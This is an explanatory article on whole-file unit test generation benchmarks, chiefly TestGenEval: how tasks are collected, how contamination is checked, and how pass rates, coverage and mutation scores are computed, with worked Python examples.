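# Whole-file unit test generation benchmarks such as TestGenEval

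## What the task asks of a model

Whole-file test generation benchmarks measure how well a language model can write tests for existing software. The model receives one source file from a real project and returns a complete set of tests for it. A scoring program then runs the tests, measures how much of the source file they execute and counts how many planted bugs they catch. *TestGenEval* (Jain, Synnaeve and Rozière, 2024) contains 1,210 such tasks from 11 open-source Python projects, including the web framework Django and the plotting library Matplotlib.

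### Tests, and why projects keep them

A unit test is a short piece of code that runs a small part of a program, often a single function, and checks the result. In one example from the documentation of *unittest*, Python's built-in testing library, a test converts the text "foo" to capitals and checks that the result is "FOO". The statement that performs this check is called an assertion. It compares what the code returned with the expected result, and the test fails if the two differ. An assertion can also check that the code raises an error. Another test in the same example checks that Python refuses to split a sentence when the separator is a number instead of text.

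All the tests for one source file form its test suite, and the source file is called the file under test. Developers usually keep the suite in a separate file. Python's documentation lists several reasons for this, including that programmers are less tempted to change a test just to make it agree with the code.

Tests for code that already works will mostly pass when they are written, but they become useful later, as developers change the software. A change to one function can break another that relies on it. When something that used to work stops working, programmers call it a regression. Regression testing means rerunning the old tests after each change, so that developers can notice a regression when a test that used to pass fails.

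### One task from start to finish

Jain and colleagues illustrate the task with a toy class from a game. (A class is a template for objects that bundle data with the functions that act on it.) The class, `Character`, has a function `level_up` that adds one to the character's level and a function `damage` that reduces the character's health. The real tasks have the same form but use much longer files.

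The model gets a single message containing the text of the source file, the file's name and a few sample import lines. An import line gives one Python file access to the code in another, and a test file with a wrong import line cannot call that code. The correct line depends on how the project arranges its folders, which a model may not be able to tell from one file, so Jain and colleagues supply examples. They ask for a test file that "obtains high coverage", meaning one that executes as much of the source file as possible. They also require that the name of every test begin with `test`, that imports and setup come first, and that the reply contain only the test file. The model does not see the project's own tests or its other source files, and in the original experiments it could not run its tests before submitting them.

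For the toy class, one test in the reply might look like this:

```python
def test_character_levels_up():
    hero = Character()
    hero.level_up()
    assert hero.level == 2
```

The assertion in the last line is correct only if new characters start at level 1. If they start at level 0, the test fails even though `level_up` works. The model has to find the starting level elsewhere in the file.

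The benchmark first runs the suite against the unmodified source file. A single wrong expectation makes a test fail, and a long suite has more places for such an error, so the benchmark records both whether the whole suite passed and whether at least one test did. It then records line coverage, the share of the file's lines that the tests execute.

High coverage is weak evidence of good testing. A test could call `level_up` without checking the level afterwards and still get credit for executing the line. In slides for a talk on the benchmark, Jain and colleagues describe pass rates and coverage as easy to game by calling the code and then asserting something that is always true.

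The benchmark therefore also plants bugs. A program makes many copies of the source file, called mutants, each with one small artificial error, and runs the suite against every copy. In one mutant of the toy class, `level_up` might subtract one instead of adding one. The test above would then fail, because the level would be 0 instead of 2, and so catch the bug. A test with no real assertion would still pass and miss the bug. The mutation score is the share of planted bugs that the suite catches.

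TestGenEval includes a smaller task as well, test completion, in which the model adds one test to a suite that the project's developers wrote.

### The oracle problem

The hard part of writing an assertion is determining the expected value. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, divides a test into an input, the program under test, its output, and an oracle, which decides whether the output is correct. The review's running example is a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except those divisible by 100 but not by 400. Given 1900, the function correctly returns false, but nobody can tell that the result is correct without knowing the leap-year rule.

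Suppose a leap-year function omits the century rule and returns true for 1900. A tester who works out the expected value from the calendar will write false, and the failing test will expose the bug. If the tester instead takes the expected value from the code, the test will expect true and pass despite the bug. It will then fail when someone corrects the function, and that person may think the correction is a mistake.

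This is the oracle problem: the tester needs to know what the code should do, but the code shows only what it does. *Large Language Models for Unit Testing* (2025), another review, states that an oracle must capture the intended design and not merely reflect the implementation. *Production Monitoring to Improve Test Suites* (2020) cites a survey by Barr and colleagues that distinguishes specified, derived and implicit oracles. A specified oracle is based on a written statement of what the program should do, and a derived oracle on other evidence, such as records of how the program behaved in use. An implicit oracle covers behavior that is wrong in almost any program, such as a crash.

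*Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) defines an oracle as the expected result of a given test on a given revision of the software. It rejects as unreasonable the common assumption that each system has one true oracle, since two engineers may expect different results. The revision matters in regression testing because when developers change a behaviour on purpose, the old expected value becomes wrong although nothing has broken.

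TestGenEval gives the model no separate specification, so it has to rely on function names, the developers' comments in the file, and general knowledge. One function, for example, opens with a comment that it returns an empty string if a certain path does not exist, which a test could assert almost directly. The model has to work out many of the other expected values from the code itself.

The benchmark assumes that the code under test is correct, so it counts a failing test against the model even if the test has exposed a real bug. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this may happen and list it among their limitations, adding that all test generation benchmarks make the same assumption. Their own toy example contains such a bug. As printed, `damage` takes a value named `health` but subtracts `heath`, presumably a typo, so any test that calls the function would crash. The benchmark would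 count that test as failing, although it would help a developer find the bug.

It is sensible to assume that the existing code is correct. The 11 projects are popular and well maintained, so most of their code probably does what its developers want, and without some such rule nobody could score 1,210 files automatically. Jain and colleagues also point out that tests based on this assumption can still catch bugs in later versions, which is the purpose of regression testing.

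Treating the code's actual behaviour as correct affects which skill the task measures, because a model then has to predict what the code will return in order to write a passing assertion. A model that traces code accurately will do well even if it doesn't know what the code is for, and will do better than one that understands what the developers intended but is weaker on the details of execution.

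Some evidence suggests that language models tend to write assertions that capture what a program does rather than what it was meant to do. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites experiments by Konstantinou and colleagues that found this tendency. In a follow-up study, tests that models generated from faulty code inherited its faults, and the rate of fault detection dropped from 25% to about 14%. Those experiments used single functions, so the effect may well differ in size for whole files.

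### Why a whole file is harder

The leap-year function takes a number, returns true or false and depends on nothing else. A file in TestGenEval contains 58 functions on average, and Jain and colleagues give two figures for its average length, 782 lines and 1,157 lines. Many of the functions call one another, and many work on objects defined in other files. A test has to build those objects in a valid state before it can check anything.

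Sometimes building the real object is impractical, as when a function needs a database or a mail server. Testers can then mock the object, replacing it with an imitation whose responses they have fixed in advance. The documentation of *unittest.mock*, Python's standard mocking library, shows how to replace a function with a mock that always returns 3 and then check that the code called it with the right inputs. A mock can also raise an error on demand, so a test can check how the code handles a failure that would be hard to cause with the real object.

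The model is not given the project's other files, but Jain and colleagues do not consider this a major limitation because the model can mock whatever it cannot see. A mock only has to satisfy the code that uses it, and much of that code is in the file under test, which the model can read. Even so, the models often got the mocks wrong in practice.

One of the files contains `QuerySet`, the class Django uses to manage database records. A `QuerySet` usually takes a description of the records, which is complicated to build but optional. OpenAI's GPT-4o left it out and checked that the result displayed as an empty set. This test, about the simplest possible, passed. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral's Codestral 22B did not test the empty case and relied on calls or imports that do not work in Django.

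On another file, Llama was the only one of the three models to succeed, and GPT-4o and Codestral made similar mistakes. The class under test compares two states of a project to find what changed. GPT-4o mocked both states, but its mock of the first lacked data that the class's own set-up code reads, so the set-up failed.

Mocks can also cause endless loops. In the test completion task, Codestral passed a mock to a Django function that follows a chain of error records to its end. According to Python's documentation, a basic mock creates any attribute when code looks it up, so each record led to another mock and the loop never finished.

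Even when a mock works, its responses reflect the tester's beliefs about the real object. If those beliefs are wrong, the test may pass under conditions that never occur in use.

For some files, no model produced a working test. One of them contains a function from the astronomy library Astropy that writes a table of cosmological parameters to a LaTeX file. To check this function, a test must either specify the text expected in the file or mock the write operation. The project's web page, *TestGenEval*, attributes an unsolved case of this kind to missing context or complex mocking.

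### Earlier tools and benchmarks

Programs that write tests are older than language models. EvoSuite, for Java, and Pynguin, for Python, search for tests by generating many sequences of function calls, keeping those that execute more of the code, and varying them to try to execute more. Because these tools run the code, they can record the values it produces and use them as the expected values. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* notes that EvoSuite and a similar tool, Randoop, assert the current behaviour and so assume the code is correct. TestGenEval makes the same assumption, but a model that cannot run the code has to predict the expected values instead of recording them.

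Most benchmarks for language models used short, self-contained programs. TestEval, for example, takes its 210 programs from LeetCode, a website of programming puzzles, and the top models' tests already execute nearly 100% of the lines, so the scores barely distinguish these models. Other benchmarks used code from real projects but set a narrower or different task. According to Jain and colleagues, TeCo and ConTest compared the text of a generated test with the original without running it, and ATLAS and TOGA required only the missing assertion. SWT-Bench runs generated tests on real projects, but each test targets one known bug and should fail before developers fix that bug and pass afterwards.

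A model that scores high on TestGenEval can write tests that run, cover much of an unfamiliar file, and fail when someone makes a small artificial change to that file. Developers also want to know whether the model can find the bugs that people really make. People who train models want to use it to write graders, which are programs that accept or reject solutions nobody has written yet. How much can we infer about either ability from the scores?

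## How source files and their tests are collected

A generated test suite only runs inside a working copy of its project, with the right library versions installed. Setting this up for many old versions of 11 projects would take a long time. Jain and colleagues avoided much of this work by starting from SWE-bench, an earlier benchmark in which models fix user-reported bugs in open-source Python projects.

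### From bug fixes to file pairs

Each SWE-bench task comes from a pull request, a set of changes that a developer proposes to a project on the code-sharing site GitHub. The task includes a container image, which is a packaged copy of the project as it stood at the time, along with the software it needs to run. Some of these images did not build, so Jain and colleagues repaired them by hand, installing missing libraries and editing the lists of requirements until every project's tests ran. They then added tools to measure coverage and create mutants.

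Jain and colleagues then paired the source and test files in each pull request by name. By the usual convention, the tests for `character.py` are in `test_character.py`. A matching name does not prove that the tests belong to the file, so they also ran the human-written tests and checked that these executed some part of the source file. To keep the benchmark quick to run, they dropped tests that took longer than 60 seconds.

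Because of these filters, every file in the benchmark already has a working and fairly fast test suite and was selected through a bug that somebody reported and fixed. The benchmark excludes files that nobody has managed to test, although a developer might want the most help with those.

The result is 1,210 pairs with 68,647 human-written tests, about 57 per file. Django supplies 451 of the pairs, the algebra library SymPy 239 and the machine-learning library scikit-learn 192, together about 73% of the total, while the web framework Flask supplies two. (The counts for the 11 projects add up to 1,212, so the paper has a small error somewhere.) An average over all pairs therefore mostly reflects performance on three projects, and Django alone has more than a third of the weight.

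Every mutant requires another run of the test suite, so the full benchmark takes a lot of computation. Jain and colleagues also provide a Lite version with 160 pairs, made by applying the same steps to the smaller edition of SWE-bench. The same three projects supply an even larger share of its pairs, 80%. Lite results are also noisier, with a reported 95% interval for pass rates of 5.6%, compared with 3.1% on the full set. GPT-4o has the highest coverage on the full set but falls behind Llama 3.1 405B on Lite.

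The paper gives two different average lengths for test files, 943 and 677 lines, and also gives two for source files. One count may leave out blank lines and comments, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

The other discrepancy is in the coverage of the human-written suites. The main text gives a median line coverage of 60.4%, while an appendix reports approximately 80% by the end of the suite. If the second figure is an average over the same files, the two are barely compatible, because half the files would need coverage of almost exactly 60.4% and the other half almost exactly 100%. This matters because the developers' coverage is the natural baseline for a model's. GPT-4o's 35% is more than half of the first figure but less than half of the second.

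### What the prompt leaves out

The prompt first describes the model as "an expert Python automated testing assistant", then gives the file and the formatting rules covered above. The instructions call for high coverage but not for tests that would catch bugs, although the benchmark scores suites on both. They also don't specify which testing library the project uses.

The largest omission is the rest of the project. Jain and colleagues explain that most leading models could not have fitted all of a project's files into their context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. That reason has weakened since 2024 because agents can now search a project and open only the files they need.

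When the file under test was too long for a model's context window, Jain and colleagues cut text from the beginning, which in a Python file usually contains the imports and often the first definitions. They found that a longer context improved coverage only slightly, since a model can still write tests for the part of the file it is given.

TestGenEval's use of a single prompt has probably lowered some models' scores a little without changing the broad ranking. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python*, Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues (2026) tried four prompts with ten model configurations on 100 Python classes. The shortest prompt had 18 lines. The longest, which they wrote themselves, had 77 and told the model to write tests that would catch mutants. It gave the best mutation score for seven of the ten configurations, but no prompt was best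 for all of them. Neither the choice of model nor the choice of prompt explained much of the variation in mutation scores, though the model explained more (roughly 2.2%) than the prompt (roughly 0.6%). This evidence is indirect because the classes are much easier to test than TestGenEval's files.

### Three versions of test completion

In test completion the model does see some of the project's test file. Jain and colleagues cut each file at three points, to imitate three stages in a developer's work:

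- **First:** the model gets the imports and set-up code of the test file and writes the first test.
- **Last:** it gets everything except the final test and writes a test to finish the suite.
- **Extra:** it gets the complete suite and writes one more test.

In all three versions, the model is also given the source file and told that the new test should ideally improve coverage. There is much more room for improvement at the start, where the developers' first test adds about 40 percentage points of coverage on average. In the extra setting, a model has to find something the developers left out.

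The existing tests also show the model how to import the code, which library to use and how to build the objects the functions need, which the full task does not. A model that does well at test completion may therefore be copying a working set-up it could not have written itself.

### How other benchmarks choose their tasks

Jain and colleagues compare TestGenEval with three other benchmarks by whether each uses whole files, includes human-written tests, requires a full test suite and measures the mutation score. TestEval has only one of these properties, human-written tests. SWT-Bench, with 1,762 tasks, uses whole files and includes human-written tests, but does not require a full suite. R2E, with 246 tasks, requires a suite of equivalence tests, which check that a piece of code gives the same output as a reference copy. Only TestGenEval has all four properties, but its creators chose which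 properties to compare.

In *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider the use of whole files a weakness in a benchmark, because developers usually test one function at a time. Their benchmark, ULT, contains 3,909 Python functions, each with many branches and few dependencies on other code. The model writes one test per request, and each request includes the tests it has already written.

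Both positions have some merit. Developers tend to write tests a few at a time, and hardly anyone writes 57 at once. But Huang and colleagues removed functions that depend on other custom code, and those dependencies cause much of the difficulty in real projects. ULT tests reasoning about complicated logic, while TestGenEval also requires getting the code to run.

Al-Ahmad and colleagues chose the class, a unit between the two. If a suite crashes, has a broken import or times out during mutation testing, they exclude it from the score comparison and report separately how many suites ran, whereas TestGenEval's main averages count such a suite as zero. Excluding failures shows how good the working suites are, but it can inflate the mutation score of a model that fails on the hard classes, because only the easy ones are counted. Coverage was near 100% for every combination of model and prompt,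 which suggests that the 100 classes are too easy for coverage to distinguish current models.

More recent designs take their tasks from changes to a project. Developers record each change as a commit, a saved step in the project's history, so a benchmark can compare the code and its tests before and after. Wang, Wang and Nie (2026) did this for open-source Java projects in *TestEvo-Bench*. They began with 59,950 candidate records from 152 projects and ran the old and new tests against the old and new code. After removing tests with no clear link to the change and changes that only reorganised code, they had 746 tasks that call for new tests and 509 that call for updates to old ones.

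A new test succeeds only if it passes on the new code and fails on the old. In one task, a function checks whether a text contains a call to `eval`. The old version recognised the call only when it was the whole text, while the new version finds it anywhere. A test that puts other text around the call will fail on the old code. A test with the call alone will pass on both versions, so it does not succeed, because it doesn't test the change.

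This rule partly substitutes for mutants, because the old code serves as a realistic wrong version. But Wang and colleagues also count a test as failing on the old code if it does not compile there. When a commit adds a new function, any test that calls it therefore counts as failing on the old code, even if the test checks nothing.

In TEBench, the benchmark in *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* by Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), the model gets a whole project and a commit and must find which tests need attention, whereas Wang and colleagues tell it which test file and functions are involved. Filtering reduced 67,670 commits to 314 tasks from 10 Java projects. In one task, the developers of jsoup, a library for reading web pages, changed how it indents its output. The change broke several tests, but another kept passing because it removed all line breaks before comparing the texts, so it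 could no longer detect mistakes in the new layout. The developers rewrote that test too, and the model must identify it as needing a rewrite even though it doesn't fail.

In *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to write a complete test suite for each of 165 command-line applications from a written specification alone. The benchmarks above all provide the code to test. The projects' own documentation was not detailed enough, so Egashira and colleagues had an agent write detailed specifications from existing tests. They also created an average of 74 mutants per application, each breaking a single requirement in the specification.

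| Benchmark | Language | Tasks | What the model receives | What it writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TestGenEval | Python | 1,210 | One source file | A full suite |
| ULT | Python | 3,909 | One function | Tests, one at a time |
| The 100-class study | Python | 100 | One class | A full suite |
| TestEvo-Bench | Java | 1,255 | A project, a change and the relevant test file | New or updated tests |
| TEBench | Java | 314 | A project and a change | All the test changes it finds necessary |
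| TestSuiteBench | Rust, Go, C and C++ | 165 | A specification | A full suite |

### Whether models have already seen the tests

All 11 projects in TestGenEval are public, including their tests. Language models are trained partly on public code, so a model's training data may include the developers' test suite for a file, and the model may reproduce parts of it. This problem, known as contamination, would raise a model's score without showing that the model can test unfamiliar code.

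Jain and colleagues looked for contamination by measuring perplexity, which expresses how well a model predicts a text. A model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. For a text of N tokens, perplexity is:

```
perplexity = exp( -(1/N) × sum of log p(token | all earlier tokens) )
```

Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the actual tokens. If a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the perplexity is about 2.3. A model that predicts every token with certainty has a perplexity of 1. Text that a model has memorised should therefore have a very low perplexity.

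Jain and colleagues measured the perplexity of ten random tests from the benchmark using Llama 3.1 8B. It was 2.0, compared with 1.6 for common, older GitHub code of similar length. Because the model predicted the tests less well, they concluded that contamination was unlikely.

The measurement is weak support for that conclusion. Ten tests are a tiny sample from 68,647, and the paper reports no spread for them. Llama 3.1 8B is one of the three smallest models in the study, and larger models generally memorise more. The comparison is also poor because code that is common on GitHub has probably appeared in the training data many times, so a test that appeared only once or twice could easily have a higher perplexity. Some code is also easier to predict whether or not the model has seen it. A fairer comparison would use tests that developers wrote for the same projects after the model's training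 ended.

Their second argument, that all the models scored poorly, is more persuasive, at least for the models of 2024. A model that could reproduce Django's test suites from memory would have covered far more of the code, and any leakage would mean the true scores were even lower. But partial memorisation could still favour one model over another, and the argument weakens as scores rise. It's also hard to define contamination for this task, because a model that isn't shown the rest of Django has to rely on what it learned about Django in training, and some of that may have come from the tests.

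A stricter method looks for memorised text directly. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), the researchers let a model answer a benchmark question and then keep writing. After answering problem 66 of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, one model produced problems 67 to 70 in order. The researchers count a problem as leaked only if the question and the reference answer both match in full, ignoring capitals and spacing. By this standard, 9.1% of HumanEval had leaked into the recent model DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. Such a match is strong evidence of leakage, but a model can also benefit from text that it cannot recite word for word.

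Outsiders can rarely check for contamination by inspecting the training data, because developers often do not disclose it (*Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation*, 2025). *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024) argues that contamination is probably unavoidable for models trained on so much text. It presents a new set of problems to get around this, but accepts that leakage cannot be controlled after publication.

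Benchmark designers have tried several remedies. To build ULT, Huang and colleagues searched The Stack v2, a large public collection of code, for tests of each candidate function and kept only the functions for which they found none. They have not published their own reference tests. A second set of 18,169 functions, PLT, adds the functions that do have public tests. Averaged over 12 models, line coverage was 45% on ULT and 55% on PLT, and mutation scores were 40% and 51%. The share of correct tests is 41% and 47% in the abstract, but about 13% and 48% in the detailed results.

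Memorised tests may explain part of this gap, but functions with public tests may also be easier to test, which could be why somebody tested them. The search for public tests is also crude. It looks for names such as `test_level_up` and for assertions that start with the function's name, so it would probably miss the first section's test of `level_up`, which is named `test_character_levels_up` and checks `hero.level`. The functions come from The Stack v2, so a model may have been trained on the code even if it was never trained on a test for it.

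According to the 2025 review, Azanza and colleagues used projects without publicly accessible test suites. Egashira and colleagues disconnect their agents from the internet, which prevents the agents from looking up an application's tests but doesn't remove any that the underlying model memorized in training.

The dates in TestEvo-Bench allow a more direct check for contamination, since anyone can score a model only on tasks newer than its training data. Wang and colleagues found that success at writing new tests fell gradually as the tasks became more recent, while success at updating old tests stayed fairly stable. Contamination could explain the decline, but newer tasks may also be harder or come from different projects. The newest tasks date from 2025 and the tested models from 2026, so even those tasks may have been in the training data. Wang and colleagues plan to keep adding tasks,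 but the check will work only if they add them faster than developers release new models.

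## How a generated suite is scored

TestGenEval scores a model's test suites with six numbers. Two are pass rates, two measure coverage and two measure how many planted bugs the suites catch. A short function is enough to show how they differ. It prices a parcel and refuses anything that weighs more than 20 kilograms:

```python
def shipping(weight, express):
    if weight > 20:
        raise ValueError("too heavy")
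    cost = 5 + 2 * weight
    if express:
        cost = cost * 2
    return cost
```

The price is 5 plus 2 for each kilogram, and express delivery doubles it. All seven lines count as executable. The `def` line creates the function, so it runs as soon as a test file imports the code.

Suppose that two models each write a suite with one test:

```python
# Suite A
def test_express():
    shipping(3, True)

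# Suite B
def test_standard():
    assert shipping(3, False) == 11
```

Suite A runs the function but ignores the result. Suite B checks the result, and 11 is correct (5 + 2 × 3).

### Pass rates

The pass rates are shares of all the files in the benchmark. The "@1" in their names means the model gets one attempt per file.

```
all pass@1 = files whose generated tests all pass / all files
any pass@1 = files with at least one passing generated test / all files
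```

Suites A and B both pass in full. Suppose the model adds a second test to Suite B, `assert shipping(3, True) == 17`. The function returns 22 because it doubles the whole price, whereas 17 comes from doubling only the charge for weight. The new test fails, so Suite B no longer counts towards all pass@1, but it still counts towards any pass@1 because the original test passes.

The all pass@1 metric heavily penalizes long suites. If each test independently has a 95% chance of passing, a suite of 16 tests will pass in full 44% of the time and a suite of 36 tests only 16% of the time.

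Jain and colleagues report that DeepSeekCoder 16B wrote 16 test functions per suite on average, and 23.0% of its suites passed in full. Llama 3.1 70B wrote 36 per suite, and only 7.8% passed in full. Among suites with at least one passing test, 36% and 13% passed in full. If tests passed or failed independently, these shares would both imply that a single test passes about 94% of the time, so the difference in length could explain nearly the whole gap in full-suite pass rates. The calculation is rough because it uses average lengths and because tests in one suite often share set-up code and so fail together.

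The Any pass@1 metric has the opposite fault. It gives full credit to a suite with one correct test and 35 broken ones, and writing more tests gives a model more chances to get one right. None of the six numbers shows the share of tests that pass, which a developer would probably also want to know, since failing tests are easy to delete.

A suite whose only test asserts that 1 equals 1 would get a perfect score on both pass rates.

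### Coverage

For a single file, line coverage is a simple fraction:

```
line coverage = lines the passing tests execute / executable lines in the file
```

Suite A executes six of the seven lines (86%), missing only the one that raises the error. Suite B misses that line and the one that doubles the price, so it executes five (71%). Suite A therefore has higher coverage, even though it checks nothing.

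The wrong assertion about express delivery would run the doubling line before failing. Jain and colleagues describe their main coverage figure as the coverage of passing tests, so this line should not count as covered, and Suite B's coverage should stay at five of seven.

Importing a file also adds coverage, because its `def` lines run on import. If the test that 1 equals 1 also imported `shipping`, it would cover one line of seven. An average TestGenEval file has 58 functions, so importing it runs roughly 58 `def` lines. Coverage of a few percent may therefore reflect little more than a successful import.

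Line coverage can also miss whole cases. Two tests that call `shipping(3, True)` and `shipping(25, True)` execute all seven lines, but neither covers standard delivery. Branch coverage, which TestGenEval does not report, would reveal the gap. The function has two conditions with two possible outcomes each, and these tests exercise three of the four outcomes, or 75%.

To get a model's overall coverage, the benchmark averages over all files and counts a file as zero if none of the generated tests pass. Coverage@pass is the average over only those files where at least one test passes. The two are related through any pass@1:

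```
coverage ≈ any pass@1 × coverage@pass
GPT-4o:    0.640     × 0.549         ≈ 0.35
```

Files without a passing test add nothing to total coverage, so average coverage over all files equals average coverage over files with a passing test, multiplied by the share of files that have one. The published figures match this to within rounding for nine of the ten models. The exception is CodeLlama 70B, for which the product is 7.4% and the reported coverage is 7.0%.

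Models can reach the same total coverage in different ways. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B both cover about 35%. Llama got at least one test to pass on more files (73.1% against 64.0%), but GPT-4o averaged higher coverage on the files where it succeeded (54.9% against 47.9%). Jain and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o writes better tests on average.

Coverage@pass is a risky basis for comparing models because it leaves out the files a model fails on, so each model's average comes from a different set of files. Suppose a benchmark has one easy file and one hard file. One model covers 80% of the easy file and fails on the hard one, so its coverage@pass is 80%. Another covers 80% of the easy file and 30% of the hard one, so its coverage@pass is 55%. The second model has the lower score even though it did at least as well on both files. Overall coverage counts the failed file as 0% and ranks the models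 correctly, at 40% and 55%.

### Planting bugs

Suite A scores higher than Suite B on coverage because coverage measures how much code the tests run, regardless of what they assert. The difference in assertions shows up when the suites are run on mutants, which are copies of the code with small deliberate changes. TestGenEval creates its mutants with Cosmic Ray.

Cosmic Ray makes mutants using rules called mutation operators, such as one that swaps the keywords `break` and `continue`. Cosmic Ray's *Concepts* page explains that each operator first finds every place in the file where it could apply. The tool then makes one change, runs the test suite, records the result, restores the original code and moves on to the next change. A mutant counts as caught if at least one test fails.

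Here are five mutants of `shipping`:

| Original code | Mutant | `shipping(3, False)` returns | Suite A | Suite B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `weight > 20` | `weight >= 20` | 11 | misses | misses |
| `5 + 2 * weight` | `5 - 2 * weight` | -1 | misses | catches |
| `2 * weight` | `2 / weight` | about 5.67 | misses | catches |
| `cost * 2` | `cost + 2` | 11 | misses | misses |
| `if express` | `if not express` | 22 | misses | catches |

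To catch a mutant, a suite must pass on the original file and fail on the mutant:

```
mutation score = mutants caught / all mutants
```

Suite A scores 0 of 5 and Suite B scores 3 of 5, which reverses their order on coverage.

Suite B misses two mutants for different reasons. It never executes the line that doubles the price, so its tests still pass when that line adds 2 instead. It does execute the comparison with 20, but it uses a 3-kilogram parcel, which is below the limit whether or not the limit includes 20. Only a parcel of exactly 20 kilograms would expose the change, because the original function charges 45 for it and the mutant rejects it.

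Tests written by language models often miss boundary cases. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Java function that checks whether a date is valid, and a mutant of it that rejects the first day of April. The models' tests typically used day 0, which both versions reject, or days well inside the month, which both accept.

It is sometimes useful to separate code that the tests never reach from code that they run but don't check properly. The normalised mutation score does this by leaving out the mutants whose changed code the suite does not execute:

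```
normalised mutation score = mutants caught / mutants whose changed code the suite executes
```

For Suite B this is 3 of 4, because the suite never reaches the doubling line.

TestGenEval instead reports mutation score@pass, the average mutation score over files where at least one generated test passes. This leaves out files with no passing test, whereas the normalised score leaves out unreached mutants within a file. The overall mutation score is again a product, here of the share of files with a passing test and mutation score@pass. For GPT-4o, 0.640 × 0.294 ≈ 0.188, which matches its overall mutation score of 18.8%.

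Dividing mutation score@pass by coverage@pass gives a crude estimate of the normalised score. For GPT-4o it is 54%, so its tests caught about half of the mutants (planted bugs) in the code they executed. The estimate assumes mutants are spread evenly across lines. It is probably somewhat low, because lines that run on import contain few mutants but still count as covered.

### What happens to failing tests

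Cosmic Ray scores a suite only by whether the test command's exit code indicates success. According to its *cosmic_ray package* reference, any other exit code counts as a failed test. A suite that already fails on the original file will also fail on nearly every mutant, so it will appear to catch them.

Failing tests could have badly distorted the results, since 92.5% of GPT-4o's suites did not pass in full. The benchmark appears to avoid this by removing failing tests before it plants any bugs, judging by GPT-4o's reported mutation score of 18.8%. If the benchmark had kept the failing tests, the 56.5% of files where only some of GPT-4o's tests passed would alone have pushed the score to about 56%. If it had discarded every suite with a failing test, the score could not have exceeded 7.5%.

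Removing the failing tests favors the models, but a developer who wanted to use the suite would do the same. When an assertion is wrong, the model then loses only what the failed test would have added to its score.

Mutants that make the code run forever are another source of uncertainty. Changing a loop condition can easily produce one, so Cosmic Ray stops the tests after a time limit. According to the *Concepts* page, it then marks the mutant as "incompetent", but according to the package reference, a timeout counts as a catch. The pages may describe different versions. How the tool counts timeouts could shift the scores of files with many loops.

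### Which bugs the operators create

Jain and colleagues used all of Cosmic Ray's default operators. They argue that the defaults follow good practice in the field and that keeping them all gives the most detailed results.

Cosmic Ray's defaults produce many mutants because the tool tries nearly every possible replacement. Its package reference lists 11 replacements for a plus sign, including minus, division and several operations on binary digits. *Mutation Operators*, a catalogue in the documentation of irradiate, another Python tool, lists 132 such swaps between arithmetic and binary operators and 56 between comparisons. According to the catalogue, Cosmic Ray also raises or lowers numbers by one, negates conditions, removes decorators (short annotations that modify a function) and makes loops run zero times.

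Under these rules, the seven lines of `shipping` yield about 50 mutants, 33 of which come from three arithmetic symbols. A single assertion in Suite B catches all 11 replacements of the plus sign, and only a very poor suite would catch some of those and miss others. Only one mutant turns `>` into `>=`, although off-by-one mistakes are common. Lines with a lot of arithmetic therefore strongly affect a file's score, whether or not programmers tend to make mistakes there.

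Suite B would catch roughly 32 of the 50, close to its rate of 3 in 5 on the smaller set, but Suite A would no longer score zero. When Cosmic Ray turns `weight > 20` into `weight < 20`, the function raises an error for a 3-kilogram parcel, so the test fails. Four or five of the 50 mutants cause errors like this, so a suite without assertions can still get a small mutation score.

Mutation scores are hard to compare across benchmarks that use different mutation tools. PIT, a widely used tool for Java, replaces a plus sign only with a minus sign in its default settings. A tool for another language that also tries other operators could give the same suite quite a different score, even if someone translated the code and tests exactly.

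### Mutants that no test can catch

Some changes to the code do not change what it does. Suppose the function had two more lines before the end, to prevent a negative price:

```python
    if cost < 0:
        cost = 0
```

Cosmic Ray could turn `<` into `<=`. The two versions follow different paths only when the cost is zero. The original then leaves the cost at zero and the mutant sets it to zero, so no test that checks the price can distinguish them. Researchers call this an equivalent mutant.

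Equivalent mutants lower the highest score a suite can reach. If 5 of 50 mutants are equivalent, a perfect suite scores 90%. No general method can identify all of them, because that would require deciding for any two programs whether they always behave the same.

Wang and colleagues used PIT's default operators partly because, according to its documentation, they produce few equivalent mutants. Cosmic Ray tries almost every replacement, so it may well produce more. Jain and colleagues do not estimate how many equivalent mutants their files contain. They also give no mutation score for the human-written suites, which would at least show how well competent developers do on the same mutants. Without either figure, GPT-4o's 18.8% is more useful for comparing models than for measuring how far they are from perfect.

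### The cost of running every mutant

The suite has to run again for every mutant, so a 10-second suite takes about 83 minutes to score on a file with 500 mutants. Stopping each run at the first failing test, as Cosmic Ray's documentation recommends, saves time on the mutants the suite catches but not on those it misses.

Jain and colleagues stopped mutation testing after one hour per file, which was too short for 20% of the files. If that share applies to all 1,210 files, testing the unfinished files alone takes about 242 hours of computing for each model.

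For files on which mutation testing didn't finish, the benchmark estimates the score from the mutants it tested. The estimate should be fair as long as those mutants resemble the rest. They probably do, because Cosmic Ray tests pending mutants in random order, according to its package reference. If it started at the top of each file, the score would depend mostly on the code that came first.

Jain and colleagues estimate that the resulting uncertainty averages 1.1%. If that average includes the files that finished, which have no such uncertainty, the average for unfinished files would be about 5.5%. This could matter to someone studying a single file, but it hardly affects a model's overall score, because errors in individual files mostly cancel out over a benchmark of this size.

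### Predicting the result without running the tests

An option that takes less compute is to train a model to predict the results of running the tests. *RM-RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) presents such a model for Java, Python and Go. The model reads a source file, the existing tests and one new test, then predicts whether the suite still runs successfully, whether the new test increases line coverage and whether it increases the share of mutants caught.

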